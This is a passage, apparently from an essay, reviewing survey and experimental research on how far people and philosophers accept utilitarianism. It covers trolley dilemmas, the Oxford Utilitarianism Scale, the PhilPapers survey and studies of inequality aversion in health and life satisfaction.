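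Sheskin and Baumard suggest that people may judge by fairness. Workers on either branch of a railway are in similar danger, so it can be acceptable to steer the trolley towards the smaller group. A man on a footbridge is comparatively safe, and dropping him onto the track forces him into a danger he was not in. This explanation also fits two results from the international studies. People accept Loop almost as readily as Switch, and they dislike the trap door even though nobody has to push. Fairness doesn't explain why they dislike the pole more than the trap door, since the man starts on the bridge in both stories.

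### Would you do it yourself?

People also answer differently when asked what they would do than when asked what is right. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* reviews three earlier studies in which more people said they would sacrifice one person to save several than approved of doing so. In one study, 85 per cent said they would act, but 65 per cent thought it permissible. In another, 52.5 per cent said they would act and 65.7 per cent thought it wrong, so some people said they would do something they believed was wrong.

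In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025), English and Chinese participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find the sacrifice acceptable and how likely they were to make it themselves. Both groups rated other people's approval higher than their own willingness to act. The gap was wider among the Chinese participants, who were also less likely to act in the Switch dilemma. A pollster who asks what "most people" would accept may therefore get a more utilitarian answer than one who asks respondents what they would do.

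Even the layout of a question can affect people's answers. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes an experiment that replaced the usual yes-or-no question with a choice between sacrificing one workman to save five and sacrificing five to save one. More people chose to sacrifice the one when both options and their consequences were spelled out. The six studies in *Moral preference reversals* compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one indirectly to save a few. People who judged the acts separately thought the direct killing was worse, but people who saw them side by side thought the indirect killing was worse. People probably give more weight to the larger number of lives saved when they can compare it with a smaller one. Officials who compare policies in a table also see their options side by side.

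Researchers can't test these answers with real deaths, but they have tried milder harms. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, participants had to decide whether to give one mouse an electric shock or let five others receive it. The participants didn't know the shocks were fake. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did.

Later experiments with people found a stronger link between hypothetical answers and behavior. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn describes one in which two volunteers would receive a painful shock unless the participant walked up to a third and pressed a button on that person's shoulder. Participants' hypothetical answers from two weeks earlier only modestly predicted what they did. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) used other people's one-dollar bonuses as the stakes instead. The 301 participants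 had answered ordinary trolley questions four or five years before, and those answers helped predict their decisions about the bonuses.

In the shock experiment, participants watched the volunteers receive the shocks and then faced the same choice again. According to *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, about a third switched, mostly to share the harm more equally. If a participant shocked the single volunteer the first time and let the pair be shocked the second time, each volunteer received one shock, for a total of three. Shocking the single volunteer twice would have caused only two. A utilitarian could defend sharing if a second shock hurts much more than a first, but one participant who switched simply said he or she had decided to do the opposite of last time.

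### Which morality fits these answers?

These judgments fit neither an absolute ban on killing nor utilitarianism. Most people in these studies accept the sacrifice in Switch, which an absolute ban would forbid. But many of the same people refuse to push the man, and most of the Americans in Sheskin and Baumard's experiments thought saving the greater number was optional even in Switch, while utilitarianism would require it.

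Some people may still judge these cases consistently. Up to half of the Moral Machine visitors could have chosen the sacrifice all three times, and up to a fifth could have refused it all three times. In the Japanese survey, up to 21 per cent could have approved of both sacrifices, and up to 49 per cent could have rejected both. Even someone who always sacrifices the one need not be a utilitarian, because she may think that people should save the most lives in an emergency but be guided by their promises in most other matters.

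A follower of Hare would expect well-brought-up people to recoil from pushing the man, but need not agree that they are right to refuse. A deontologist will say that people have noticed a real moral difference, although she then has to explain why so many of them, like Thomson, accept the sacrifice in Loop. The surveys can't show which view is right.

The Switch and Footbridge cases are more useful for predicting which policies people will tolerate. A vaccine that saves thousands and kills a few resembles Switch, since the deaths are a side effect and nobody uses physical force on the victims. Most people would probably let officials decide by the number of lives saved. Taking a healthy visitor's organs resembles Footbridge, and officials who defended it on the grounds that it saved five patients would lose the support of much of the public.

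## How many people, and how many philosophers, accept the view as a whole?

Someone who would push the man off the footbridge may be a utilitarian, or may just mind killing less than most people do. Trolley questions don't distinguish the two because they don't cover the other things utilitarianism requires. A utilitarian would push because she thinks every life counts equally, so she should also give up much of her income for strangers and care as much about foreigners as about her neighbours.

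*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) reviews earlier research on people who approve of such sacrifices. On average, these people have more psychopathic traits than others and agree more with egoism, the view that people should pursue only their own interests. In their answers, participants also favor saving relatives over strangers and compatriots over foreigners. In one study, people who approved of sacrifices were no more likely than others to approve of lies that would do more good than the truth.

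Kahane and colleagues compare a psychopath who would happily push the man with a woman who has given a kidney to a stranger and donates most of her money, but recoils from pushing anyone. A trolley survey would count the psychopath as the utilitarian. Neither accepts the whole theory, though the woman is arguably much closer to it.

### Two parts of the theory

Kahane and colleagues divide utilitarian thinking into two parts. Instrumental harm is harming someone to bring about a greater good. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone's well-being, even at a cost to oneself. A utilitarian must accept both, because each follows from the aim of producing the greatest total well-being. Other people can accept one without the other. For example, a pacifist who gives everything to the poor may accept only impartial beneficence, while a patriot who would sacrifice any number of foreigners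 for his country may accept only instrumental harm.

To measure the two parts separately, the researchers collected 94 statements and asked 11 moral philosophers, including Singer, Kagan and Norcross, how well each one distinguished utilitarians from other people. They then asked 960 online participants to rate 77 revised statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as the neutral point. From the statements that people tended to answer alike, they chose nine for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. In paraphrase, these are:

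| Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|
| People should care equally about everyone on the planet and not favour those close to them | Harming an innocent person is right if it is the only way to help several others |
| People should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one | Torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would stop a bomb from killing hundreds |
| A person must give up a leg if nothing else would save someone's life | A short period of political oppression is justified if nothing else would make people happy |
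| Failing to help someone is as bad as harming them | Innocent people sometimes have to die as collateral damage so that more people survive |
| Keeping money one doesn't need is wrong if it could do others a lot of good | |

The researchers left out a group of statements about lying and promises, partly because hardly anyone thinks that lying or breaking a promise is always wrong. That is true, but Ross objected to utilitarianism because it allows breaking a promise for a *slight* gain. A person could agree with all nine statements and still side with Ross, and a utilitarian could reject some of them. She might reject the one about political oppression, for example, because she doubts that oppression ever stays short or makes people happy.

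### How people score

*The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2025) reports how two groups of Germans scored on the nine statements, one in 2019 and the other after the Covid-19 pandemic. The table compares their average scores with those from the two original online studies.

| Sample | People | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm | All nine statements |
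|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, first study | 960 | 3.75 | 3.37 | 3.58 |
| Online, second study | 282 | 3.65 | 3.31 | 3.50 |
| Germany, 2019 | 378 | 4.33 | 3.19 | 3.82 |
| Germany, after the pandemic | 348 | 4.09 | 3.31 | 3.74 |

All four groups leaned slightly against instrumental harm. The online participants also leaned slightly against impartial beneficence, while the Germans leaned slightly towards it.

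The German participants were not representative of their country. Ambrasė and colleagues advertised the first survey through the University of Tübingen's mailing lists and with posters in the town. The average participant in both groups was about 25, and fewer than one in ten described themselves as conservative. In the second online study, Democrats scored higher on beneficence than Republicans (3.77 versus 3.32), so politics may explain part of the gap between the two countries.

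Ambrasė and colleagues had expected the pandemic to make people more utilitarian, because governments were asking individuals to make sacrifices for the general good. Instead, the average for beneficence fell. The only clear change was in the score for the statement that failing to help is as bad as doing harm, which dropped from 4.65 to 3.83. The two groups were almost entirely different people, so the drop may partly reflect who answered.

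The online studies found very few convinced utilitarians, which averages near the middle could not show on their own. Only 28 per cent of participants in the first study and 26 per cent in the second scored above the neutral point overall. Kahane and colleagues counted people as significantly utilitarian if they averaged 5 or more, a fairly low threshold only one point above neutral. Only 5 per cent of participants in the first study and 4 per cent in the second reached it.

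Scores on the two halves of the scale were barely correlated. The correlation was 0.04 in the first online study and 0.14 in the second. The German figures were 0.04 and 0.07.

In the second online study, the researchers divided the 282 participants at the middle of the scale. Of these, 50 were high on both halves, 67 only on beneficence, 47 only on harm and 118 on neither. If the halves had been unrelated, about 40 people would have been high on both by chance.

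Moral philosophers answered very differently, with a correlation of 0.75 between the halves in a sample of 81. Philosophers probably know that both halves follow from one principle, so those who accept the principle accept both and those who reject it are free to reject both. The sampling may have exaggerated the correlation, because the researchers deliberately approached groups that leaned towards utilitarianism, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, and groups that leaned against it, such as the conservative Anscombe Bioethics Centre. More than half of the 81 were graduate students, but the correlation was just as strong among them as among the more senior philosophers. Either people learn the connection early in their training or those who already think this way are more likely to study moral philosophy.

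### Who agrees with which half?

Among the 282 online participants, the two halves of the scale appealed to different kinds of people. The table shows how each half correlates with several traits and attitudes. In a sample of this size, a correlation closer to zero than about 0.12 could easily be due to chance.

| Trait or attitude | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy for people in trouble | 0.33 | −0.16 |
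| Feeling close to people all over the world | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Amount of an imagined $100 bonus given to charity | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Wanting to protect the environment for future people | 0.14 | −0.21 |
| Religiousness | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Economic conservatism | −0.12 | 0.18 |
| Psychopathic traits | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The figures for sympathy may help explain why so few people accept the whole theory. People who feel for others tend to want to help strangers, but they also tend to dislike hurting anyone for the greater good. A utilitarian needs to share their concern for strangers but be willing to hurt someone when doing so serves the greater good.

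Religious participants scored slightly higher on beneficence, perhaps because Christians are taught to love their neighbours and give to the poor. Pope John Paul II condemned utilitarianism for treating persons as things, but his criticism was mainly of the other half, instrumental harm.

People who said they enjoyed hard thinking scored no higher on either half than anyone else. These results do not support the claim, which utilitarians often make, that their view comes from careful reasoning and rival views come from gut feeling. However, people who enjoy hard thinking are not necessarily good at it.

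The two halves may not be completely separate, because people who scored high on beneficence were also somewhat more willing to accept sacrifices in dilemmas like Footbridge (a correlation of 0.21). An earlier study by some of the same researchers found no such link, and they suggest the wording of the dilemmas may explain the difference.

### Indifference to harm or concern for results?

Kahane and colleagues argued in 2015 that approving of sacrifices reflects antisocial tendencies rather than genuine utilitarianism. In *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018) defended the older trolley research, much of it by Greene, who co-wrote the paper. They noted that a person can approve of a sacrifice either because she cares a lot about saving lives or because she doesn't much mind harming people. Answers to an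 ordinary dilemma don't show which reason applies, so they used a method called process dissociation.

The method pairs each dilemma in which causing harm does more good than bad with another in which it doesn't. For example, the police might torture a man to find a bomb that would kill hundreds, or to find a stolen bicycle. Someone who judges by results approves only of torturing him to find the bomb. Someone who hates causing harm rejects both, and someone who doesn't mind it may accept both.

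Suppose a person rejects a share *p* of the worthwhile harms and a share *q* of the pointless ones. The method assumes that she judges by results with probability *U*, and that when she doesn't, she rejects the harm with probability *D*. She then rejects worthwhile harms only when she is not judging by results, so *p* = (1 − *U*)*D*. She rejects pointless harms in those cases and also whenever she judges by results, so *q* = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*. Solving these equations gives:

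*U* = *q* − *p*

*D* = *p* / (1 − *U*)

Here *U* measures concern for results and *D* measures aversion to harm. Suppose Carla and Dan both reject four out of ten worthwhile harms. A trolley survey would treat them as equally utilitarian, but their answers about pointless harms show that they differ:

| | Worthwhile harms rejected | Pointless harms rejected | Concern for results (*U*) | Aversion to harm (*D*) |
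|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 40% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Dan | 40% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.44 |

Carla dislikes harming people but does it when enough is at stake. Dan accepts harm in just as many of these cases, but mostly because harming people doesn't bother him.

When Conway and colleagues applied the method to lay people, they found that antisocial traits predicted less aversion to harm but did not predict more concern for results, and that approval of sacrifices came partly from a moral concern to reduce harm. Philosophers who called themselves utilitarians or consequentialists were especially likely to endorse sacrifices, so the dilemmas have some connection with the theory.

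Everett and Kahane (2020) accept in *Switching Tracks?* that the method is an advance, but think concern for results falls well short of utilitarianism. Saving more lives is better under nearly every moral theory, but few lay people seem to share the utilitarian view that we must kill 50 people to save 52.

Everett and Kahane also point out that in Conway and colleagues' own data, people who showed more concern for outcomes in the dilemmas were no more likely to think that the rich should do more for poor countries. Conway and colleagues accept this, and say they measured a commitment to reducing harm in the situation at hand, not to pursuing the greater good everywhere.

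The two groups therefore disagree more about the meaning of "utilitarian" than about the facts. Conway and colleagues apply the word to any judgement that favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives or other beliefs. This is a reasonable way to classify judgements, but it doesn't help much in counting people who accept the theory, since Carla might still think she owes nothing to anyone outside her own town.

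### Asking people directly

Researchers can also describe utilitarianism to people and ask whether they agree with it, as Kahane and colleagues did in their second online study. Under their description, an act is right only if it leads to the most happiness and the least suffering for all humans and animals, a person's own family counts for no more than anyone else's, and breaking a rule is always right when it leads to a better outcome.

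Participants who agreed with the statement tended to score higher on the scale, but the correlation was only 0.35, so agreement with the theory in the abstract accounted for about an eighth of the variation in scores. Agreement was more closely linked to beneficence (0.37) than to harm (0.16), so people seem to be drawn to the theory mainly by its concern for everyone. The 2019 German survey found a similar pattern when people rated how utilitarian they were, with correlations of 0.34 for beneficence and 0.23 for harm.

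People can also agree with utilitarian principles while holding others that conflict with them. Kahane and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Tanner, Medin and Iliev, in which people who endorsed utilitarian principles in the abstract did not tend to reject deontological ones. Someone might agree both that people should do whatever produces the most happiness and that torture is always wrong, and may never have had to choose between these principles because they hardly ever clash in everyday life. A pollster who asked only about happiness would overestimate support for utilitarianism. Kahane and colleagues say many people turn against the theory once they realise what it implies, as in the case of the surgeon who kills one patient to save others with his organs.

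A newer method is to ask people how they reached a particular decision. In *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026) wrote dilemmas more realistic than runaway trolleys. In one, a surgeon with a single donor heart can follow the waiting list and give it to an older patient, or ignore the list and give it to a younger patient who is more likely to survive. After deciding, participants rate from 0 to 100 how much they relied on rules, on costs and benefits, on intuition and on deliberation, with three questions about each.

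In a sample of 380 people, those who relied more on costs and benefits were more likely to break the rule, and those who relied more on rules were more likely to keep it. Adding scores on the harm half of the Oxford scale to these two ratings did not improve the researchers' predictions.

Cheung and colleagues describe reliance on rules and reliance on costs and benefits as independent of each other. This seems too strong, because the correlation between them in the same sample was −0.50. People who relied more on one usually relied less on the other, although some relied heavily on both.

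The scale explains decisions better than it identifies utilitarians. A participant who compares only the two patients is weighing benefits and harms, but she may overlook the damage to public trust if surgeons ignore waiting lists. A follower of Hare might follow the list because he thinks surgeons who keep to such rules do more good in the long run. He would report relying on rules, although his reason for following them is utilitarian.

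None of these studies measured acceptance of utilitarianism in a representative sample of any country, so they don't show what percentage of the public accepts it. The 4 or 5 per cent who passed Kahane and colleagues' test is a rough guide at best, because about 80 per cent of the participants had been to college and people can agree with most of the nine statements without accepting the theory.

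### Professional philosophers

Much better figures exist for philosophers. In October and November 2020, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 colleagues around the world to take the PhilPapers Survey. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that 1,785 of them, or 23 per cent, completed it. One question asked whether they endorsed deontology, consequentialism or virtue ethics, and they could choose more than one.

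| View | Accept it or lean towards it | Choose it and no other |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |

No view had a majority. About 15 per cent of those who answered endorsed a combination of views, which is why the first column adds up to nearly 100 per cent even though another 18 per cent gave some other answer. A philosopher who leans towards both consequentialism and deontology probably thinks results matter a great deal, but is unlikely to think that only results matter. So 21.4 per cent is the better figure for the strict claim that only results matter, though it includes people who only lean towards that claim.

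Consequentialism is also much broader than utilitarianism, since a consequentialist can value things other than total well-being. The survey had no question about utilitarianism itself.

In the sample of 81 moral philosophers, 36 called themselves consequentialists of some kind. Of those, 19 said they were utilitarians, including 11 act utilitarians. If consequentialists in the larger survey were divided in the same way, a rough estimate is that about 16 per cent of philosophers would lean towards utilitarianism and 9 per cent towards act utilitarianism. The true figures could easily be lower, because the smaller sample included people from groups that Kahane and colleagues had chosen for their utilitarian leanings.

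Bentham's version of the theory has even less support. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 12.7 per cent of the 967 philosophers who answered a question about well-being favoured hedonism or a similar view, on which well-being depends only on a person's experiences. More than half preferred to define well-being by a list of goods. Bentham and Sidgwick both held that well-being is pleasure and freedom from pain, so probably no more than about one philosopher in eight agrees with them on both morality and well-being.

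The survey also asked what one ought to do in two of the trolley cases. In Switch, 63.4 per cent favoured turning the trolley and 13.3 per cent opposed it. In Footbridge, 22.0 per cent favoured pushing the man and 56.0 per cent opposed it. Most of the remaining respondents did not pick a side.

Fewer philosophers favoured pushing the man (382) than favoured consequentialism (532), so at least 150 consequentialists, or 28 per cent, did not say that one ought to push him. Some of them may be rule utilitarians, or may count a killing as a bad result in itself. Others may lean towards consequentialism without following it in every case.

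In an earlier survey, which Bourget and Chalmers ran in 2009, 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. The difference between that figure and the 30.6 per cent in 2020 does not show that support rose, because the surveys used different methods. The 2020 survey covered a much wider group than the 2009 survey, which was limited to 99 departments, most of them highly ranked. It also made it easier to endorse several views at once, which raises the figure for each view. Its percentages exclude people who skipped the question or did not know enough to answer, whom the 2009 percentages included.

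If we counted only people who chose consequentialism alone, support would appear to have fallen slightly, to 21.4 per cent. To measure real change, PhilPeople separately compares only answers that chose a single option, from similar departments, the same departments or the same people.

Nobody knows how the 77 per cent who did not complete the 2020 survey would have answered. Outside six mainly English-speaking countries, the organisers invited only philosophers who publish in English, so the results are weak evidence about the views of philosophers who work in other languages.

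### American bioethicists

Bioethicists have more influence on hospitals and health policy than most philosophers do. *Bioethicists Today* (2024) surveyed 824 of them in the United States on issues such as abortion, assisted dying and sharing scarce medical resources. Their general moral commitments predicted their answers, which suggests that moral theory makes a practical difference in this field.

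Their answers also differed from the public's, but not consistently in a utilitarian direction. Bioethicists were more likely than the public to think abortion is permissible, and less likely to think it is permissible to pay organ donors. If payment brought in more kidneys, a simple count of lives saved would favour the public's view. A utilitarian could still agree with the bioethicists if she expected payment to push poor people into sales they would later regret.

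## Do people want the greatest total, or a fairer share?

Many officials have to decide whether to spend money on people who are doing badly or on people who are already doing well, while few face a choice like the one on the footbridge. Surveys about such spending decisions are therefore a closer test of a public standard than trolley cases. They can show whether people want governments simply to add up well-being, but not whether people think that only results matter, because the choices don't involve killing anyone or breaking a promise.

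Questions about health or well-being are more useful here than questions about income, because utilitarians usually favour more equal incomes too. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, note that economists usually explain a preference for more equal incomes by the fact that extra money is worth less to people the more they have, which is compatible with Bentham's simple sum of happiness.

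### A guaranteed minimum

The best-known experiments did use money. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tried to settle the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls by putting students in something like the position both had imagined. Groups of five discussed four principles for distributing income:

- make the lowest income as high as possible, as Rawls proposed
- make the average income as high as possible
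- make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or floor
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes

The group's principle then determined which set of incomes was used. In most of the experiments, the researchers assigned these incomes to the students at random and paid them accordingly, so nobody knew in advance who would be rich.

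Of the 81 groups that made a choice, 63 wanted the highest average with a floor. Ten wanted the highest average alone, seven wanted a limit on the gap, and only one chose Rawls's principle. The Polish researchers Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa repeated the experiment in Warsaw under the communist government and got a similar result. Nine of the 12 Polish groups that reached agreement chose a floor.

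*Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) concluded from the early experiments that people balance the position of the worst-off against what everyone else can expect to gain. The students' discussions fit this conclusion, as many worried that people would starve or turn to crime without a floor, but also that a high floor would leave them little reason to work.

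Frohlich and Oppenheimer count only the ten groups that maximised average income as support for Harsanyi. But Harsanyi wanted to maximise average utility, not average income. Suppose each person's well-being equals the square root of their income in thousands of dollars. In one society, three people earn $1,000, $36,000 and $64,000, and in another they earn $16,000, $25,000 and $49,000. The first has the higher average income, about $33,700 against $30,000. But total well-being is 15 in the first and 16 in the second, so a utilitarian would choose the second. The second is also the only one that meets an income floor of $10,000.

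A student who voted for a floor may therefore have been trying to maximise well-being, which was not one of the four principles on offer. A utilitarian would still object to an absolute floor, because she would lower it if everyone else gained enough from the change. She would also ask why people just above the floor should get no help.

### Points of life satisfaction

Layard and Oparina avoided the problem with money by asking about life satisfaction on the usual scale from 0 to 10. In August 2025, the polling company YouGov put their questions to a representative sample of 2,068 adults in the United Kingdom. Respondents first rated their own lives and learned how others in the country had answered. They then read that helping someone move from 2 to 3 was worth 100 units, and rated the importance of each later step from 0 to 100.

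| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median rating | 100 (fixed) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

A utilitarian who took the points at face value would rate every step at 100. The median respondent thought the last step was worth about half as much as the first. Respondents could not rate a later step above 100, which pushed the ratings down, but the ratings also fell from 83 to 49 across the steps they were free to rate.

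Economists summarise such answers with a social welfare function. Layard and Oparina used this one:

S = Σ Uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α)

Here Uᵢ is the life satisfaction of person *i*, and α measures inequality aversion, the willingness to accept a smaller total in order to have it shared more equally. An extra point for someone at level U counts in proportion to 1/U^α. If α is 0, every point counts the same and S is the utilitarian sum. As α rises, people at the bottom count for more and more, until only the worst-off person matters. (When α is exactly 1, the formula adds logarithms instead.)

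Their median estimate of α was 0.48, so their rule is very close to adding square roots. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first would raise 19 people from 9 to 10, and the second would raise 10 people from 2 to 3.

| Way of counting | 19 people from 9 to 10 | 10 people from 2 to 3 | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the points | 19 | 10 | The first |
| Add the square roots | 19 × (√10 − √9) = 3.08 | 10 × (√3 − √2) = 3.18 | The second |

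If the first programme could help one more person, it would also score higher under the square-root formula. The median respondent is therefore a mild prioritarian, for whom a large enough gain for happy people can outweigh a smaller gain for unhappy people. A prioritarian need not value equality for its own sake. Under this formula, lowering a happy person from 9 to 8 always makes things worse, even though it makes society more equal.

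In the choice between scores of 9, 9, 2 and 6, 6, 6, someone with an α of 0.48 would still choose the first, as a utilitarian would. Above an α of about 0.59, they would choose the second. Layard and Oparina got values from 0.39 to 0.62 when they analysed the same survey answers in other ways, so the survey doesn't settle which policy a typical person would prefer.

About 21 per cent of respondents also said the questions made no sense to them at all. These people tended to give every step the same rating, as a convinced utilitarian would, and their α was −0.10. Among the 27 per cent who said the questions made complete sense, α was 0.61, high enough to favour 6, 6, 6. The overall α of 0.48 is therefore probably too low.

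People's aversion to inequality varied somewhat with their own position. Those who rated their lives at 10 had an α of only 0.14, compared with more than 0.5 for those at 4 or below. But people in the richest households were slightly more averse to inequality than people in the poorest, which self-interest would not explain.

### Choosing a policy without knowing your place in it

*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) found much stronger aversion when participants were asked about gambles. The researchers described five lives to 300 British adults. In the best life, a person loves their job, spends a lot of time with family and friends, and plays sport almost every day. In the worst, a person can't work, can't visit anyone and often struggles to pay the bills. Participants' median ratings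 for the five lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

Participants then imagined being a policymaker choosing between two policies. One gave everyone the same life, while the other gave some people a better life and the rest a worse one. The policy would affect the participants too, but they didn't know which group they would be in. At first, half the people would get the worse life. The researchers lowered this share step by step, to as little as one in a million, until the participant accepted the unequal policy.

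In the choices that did not involve deaths, 87 per cent of participants were averse to inequality. For the median participant, a two-point loss mattered four times as much as a two-point gain. If going from 2 to 4 is worth 100, going from 4 to 6 is worth 25, going from 6 to 8 about 6, and going from 8 to 10 less than 2. Other ways of combining the answers put the last figure as high as 13, but in Layard and Oparina's survey it is above 50. Someone with the median participant's weights would choose 6, 6, 6 over 9, 9, 2, because raising the third person from 2 to 6 is worth 125, while raising each of the others from 6 to 9 is worth about 7.

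Cooper and colleagues estimate that half the participants would think it better for everyone to have a life satisfaction of about 5.7 than to keep the United Kingdom's present spread, which averages 7.45. Left-wing and right-wing participants did not differ on this.

Part of the gap between the two surveys probably comes from the gambles. People tend to treat very small risks as larger than they are, so a participant who refuses a policy that would harm one person in 10,000 may not grasp how few people that is. When Cooper and colleagues corrected for this, the aversion shrank but did not disappear. Layard and Oparina point out the same pattern in research on income, where people seem less averse to inequality when they judge a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one than when they compare whole societies.

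### Years of healthy life

*Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands* (Robson, Harlass and Brück, 2026) reports an experiment that 1,101 Dutch adults completed in June 2025. Participants considered two groups who could expect 74 and 62 years of life, counting years in poor health as less than full years. Programme A would add 7 years for the healthier group and 3 for the less healthy group. Programme B would add 3 years for the healthier group. Its benefit to the less healthy group fell from 8 years in the first question to 2 in the seventh.

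When Programme B offered the less healthy group 7 years, both programmes added 10 years in total. Someone who cared only about the total would rate them equally at that point and prefer A once B's total fell below 10. The median participant still chose B when its total was 8 years, but not when it was 7.

| Type | What they chose | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality-seeking | A, even when B added at least as many years in total | 3.3% |
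| Health maximisers | Whichever programme added more years in total | 8.3% |
| Prioritarians | B at an equal or smaller total, as long as the less healthy group gained more from it | 73.1% |
| Maximin | Whichever programme was better for the less healthy group | 1.3% |
| Egalitarians | B, even when the less healthy group gained no more from it | 13.8% |

About 89 per cent of participants were thus willing to give up some total health for a more equal distribution. Only 8.3 per cent maximised total health, and 7.2 per cent did so when the researchers labelled the groups as the richest and poorest fifths of the population. These two figures may slightly understate the share of maximisers, because someone who follows Sidgwick in using equality to break ties would have chosen B when the totals were equal, and the researchers would have classified her as a prioritarian.

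The most extreme egalitarians chose B even when it gave both groups fewer years than A. A prioritarian would reject B here, because she wants to help the less healthy group and B leaves that group worse off. These egalitarians seem to value a smaller gap in itself, unless they misunderstood the question.

Many participants misunderstood the task. The main analysis includes only 472 people, because the other 629 failed a comprehension test, rushed, or gave answers that were inconsistent or impossible to classify. Those excluded were more often old, poor or less educated. Robson and colleagues adjusted the remaining sample to match the Dutch population in age, sex and education, but they couldn't correct for other differences. In Layard and Oparina's survey, confused participants had looked like utilitarians, but here they did not. About three-quarters of them gave at least some answers that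 the researchers couldn't classify, and they were more likely than careful participants to pick the same programme every time.

Dutch and British participants gave broadly similar priority to the worse off, even though the median α was 5.36 in the Dutch experiment and 0.48 in the British one. A higher α is more egalitarian, but the weights in the formula also depend on the ratio between people's scores. A life expectancy of 74 is only about 1.2 times one of 62, while a life satisfaction of 9 is 4.5 times one of 2. The median Dutch participant valued an extra year for the less healthy group at 2.6 times an extra year for the other group, and the median British respondent valued a rise in life satisfaction from 2 to 3 at about twice a rise from 9 to 10.

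Labelling the groups as rich and poor made little difference. About half the participants gave the less healthy group the same priority as before, 31 per cent gave it more once they knew it was poor, and 18 per cent gave it less. Most seem to have cared about who was in worse health rather than who had less money.

### Total or average?

Utilitarians disagree about what to maximise when a policy changes the number of people. Harsanyi favoured the highest average welfare, while Sidgwick favoured the highest total. In *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, Allanson and Robson (2024) studied 115 British adults' preferences on both how to share health and whether to create more people.

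Participants first divided budgets between two groups whose health they could raise on a scale from 0 to 100. In some rounds, each unit of money did four times as much good for one group as for the other. Suppose the groups are the same size, start with the same health and share a budget of 60. Spending it all on the group that benefits more raises everyone in that group by 60 points. Spending 12 on that group and 48 on the other raises everyone in both groups by 12 points, less than half the total gain. In more than half of these rounds, participants gave at least 80 per cent of the budget to the group that benefited less per unit of money.

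Allanson and Robson could estimate reliable preferences for 79 of the participants, and classified all but one as averse to inequality. Their threshold was strict enough that even someone who judged outcomes by adding the square roots of each group's health would not have counted as averse. The screen may have encouraged equal shares, because it showed each group's health as a bar, and making two bars level is an easy rule to follow.

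In another 12 rounds, one group would exist only if the participant chose to create it. An estimated 63 per cent of the 79 participants cared about total welfare, 22 per cent about average welfare and the rest about a mixture. But just over half would rather not create a person whose health fell below some minimum level, and only 39 per cent cared about total welfare without any such minimum.

"Total welfare" here does not mean the utilitarian sum, because it already includes the participant's aversion to inequality. Allanson and Robson used their estimates to predict which of four policies each participant would like best:

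| Policy | Health of each person | Total | Average | Predicted first choice of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 100 | 120 | 60 | 0% |
| B | 40, 60 | 100 | 50 | 7.6% |
| C | 40, 60, 50 | 150 | 50 | 92.4% |
| D | 40, 60, 50, 10 | 160 | 40 | 0% |

If health stood for well-being, a utilitarian who maximised the total would choose D, and one who maximised the average would choose A. According to the model, neither would be anyone's first choice, because most participants would rather not add a person with a health of 10, as D does, and because A leaves one person so much worse off than the other.

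### Could people be adding up well-being after all?

A utilitarian can reply that people in these surveys may have been thinking of side effects that the numbers left out. A deeply unhappy man may need more medical care, worry his family or lose his job, so raising him from 2 to 3 could help several people. Layard and Oparina asked respondents to think about public spending, which may well have brought such effects to mind. Side effects are less likely to explain the Dutch results, because respondents to the first set of questions were told only how long and how healthily each group would live. A utilitarian could still say that a healthy year at 65 adds more well-being than one at 80, when many of a person's friends have died. This would justify some priority for the less healthy group, but not a programme that gave both groups fewer years.

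Respondents may also have thought that the points on the life-satisfaction scale were unevenly spaced. If moving from 2 to 3 improves a life twice as much as moving from 9 to 10, the median British answers are exactly what a utilitarian would give. Layard and Oparina cite evidence that people space the points evenly, including that when people answer the life-satisfaction question twice, their answers vary by about the same amount at every level. But Cooper and colleagues argue that people can see a scale as evenly spaced even if some steps matter more to them than others.

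Their experiment is a better test, because participants also made choices for themselves alone. They imagined choosing between a life they were sure to have and a medical treatment that could leave them better or worse off. An uneven scale should affect these choices as much as their choices for society. Harsanyi would expect the two sets of answers to match, because his impartial chooser treats a policy as a gamble on whose life she will have.

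The median participant counted a two-point loss as 2.2 times as important as a two-point gain in their own life, but 4 times as important in society. Cooper and colleagues report that 73 per cent of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives, though this figure appears to include people who were equally averse to both, judging by a heading in the results.

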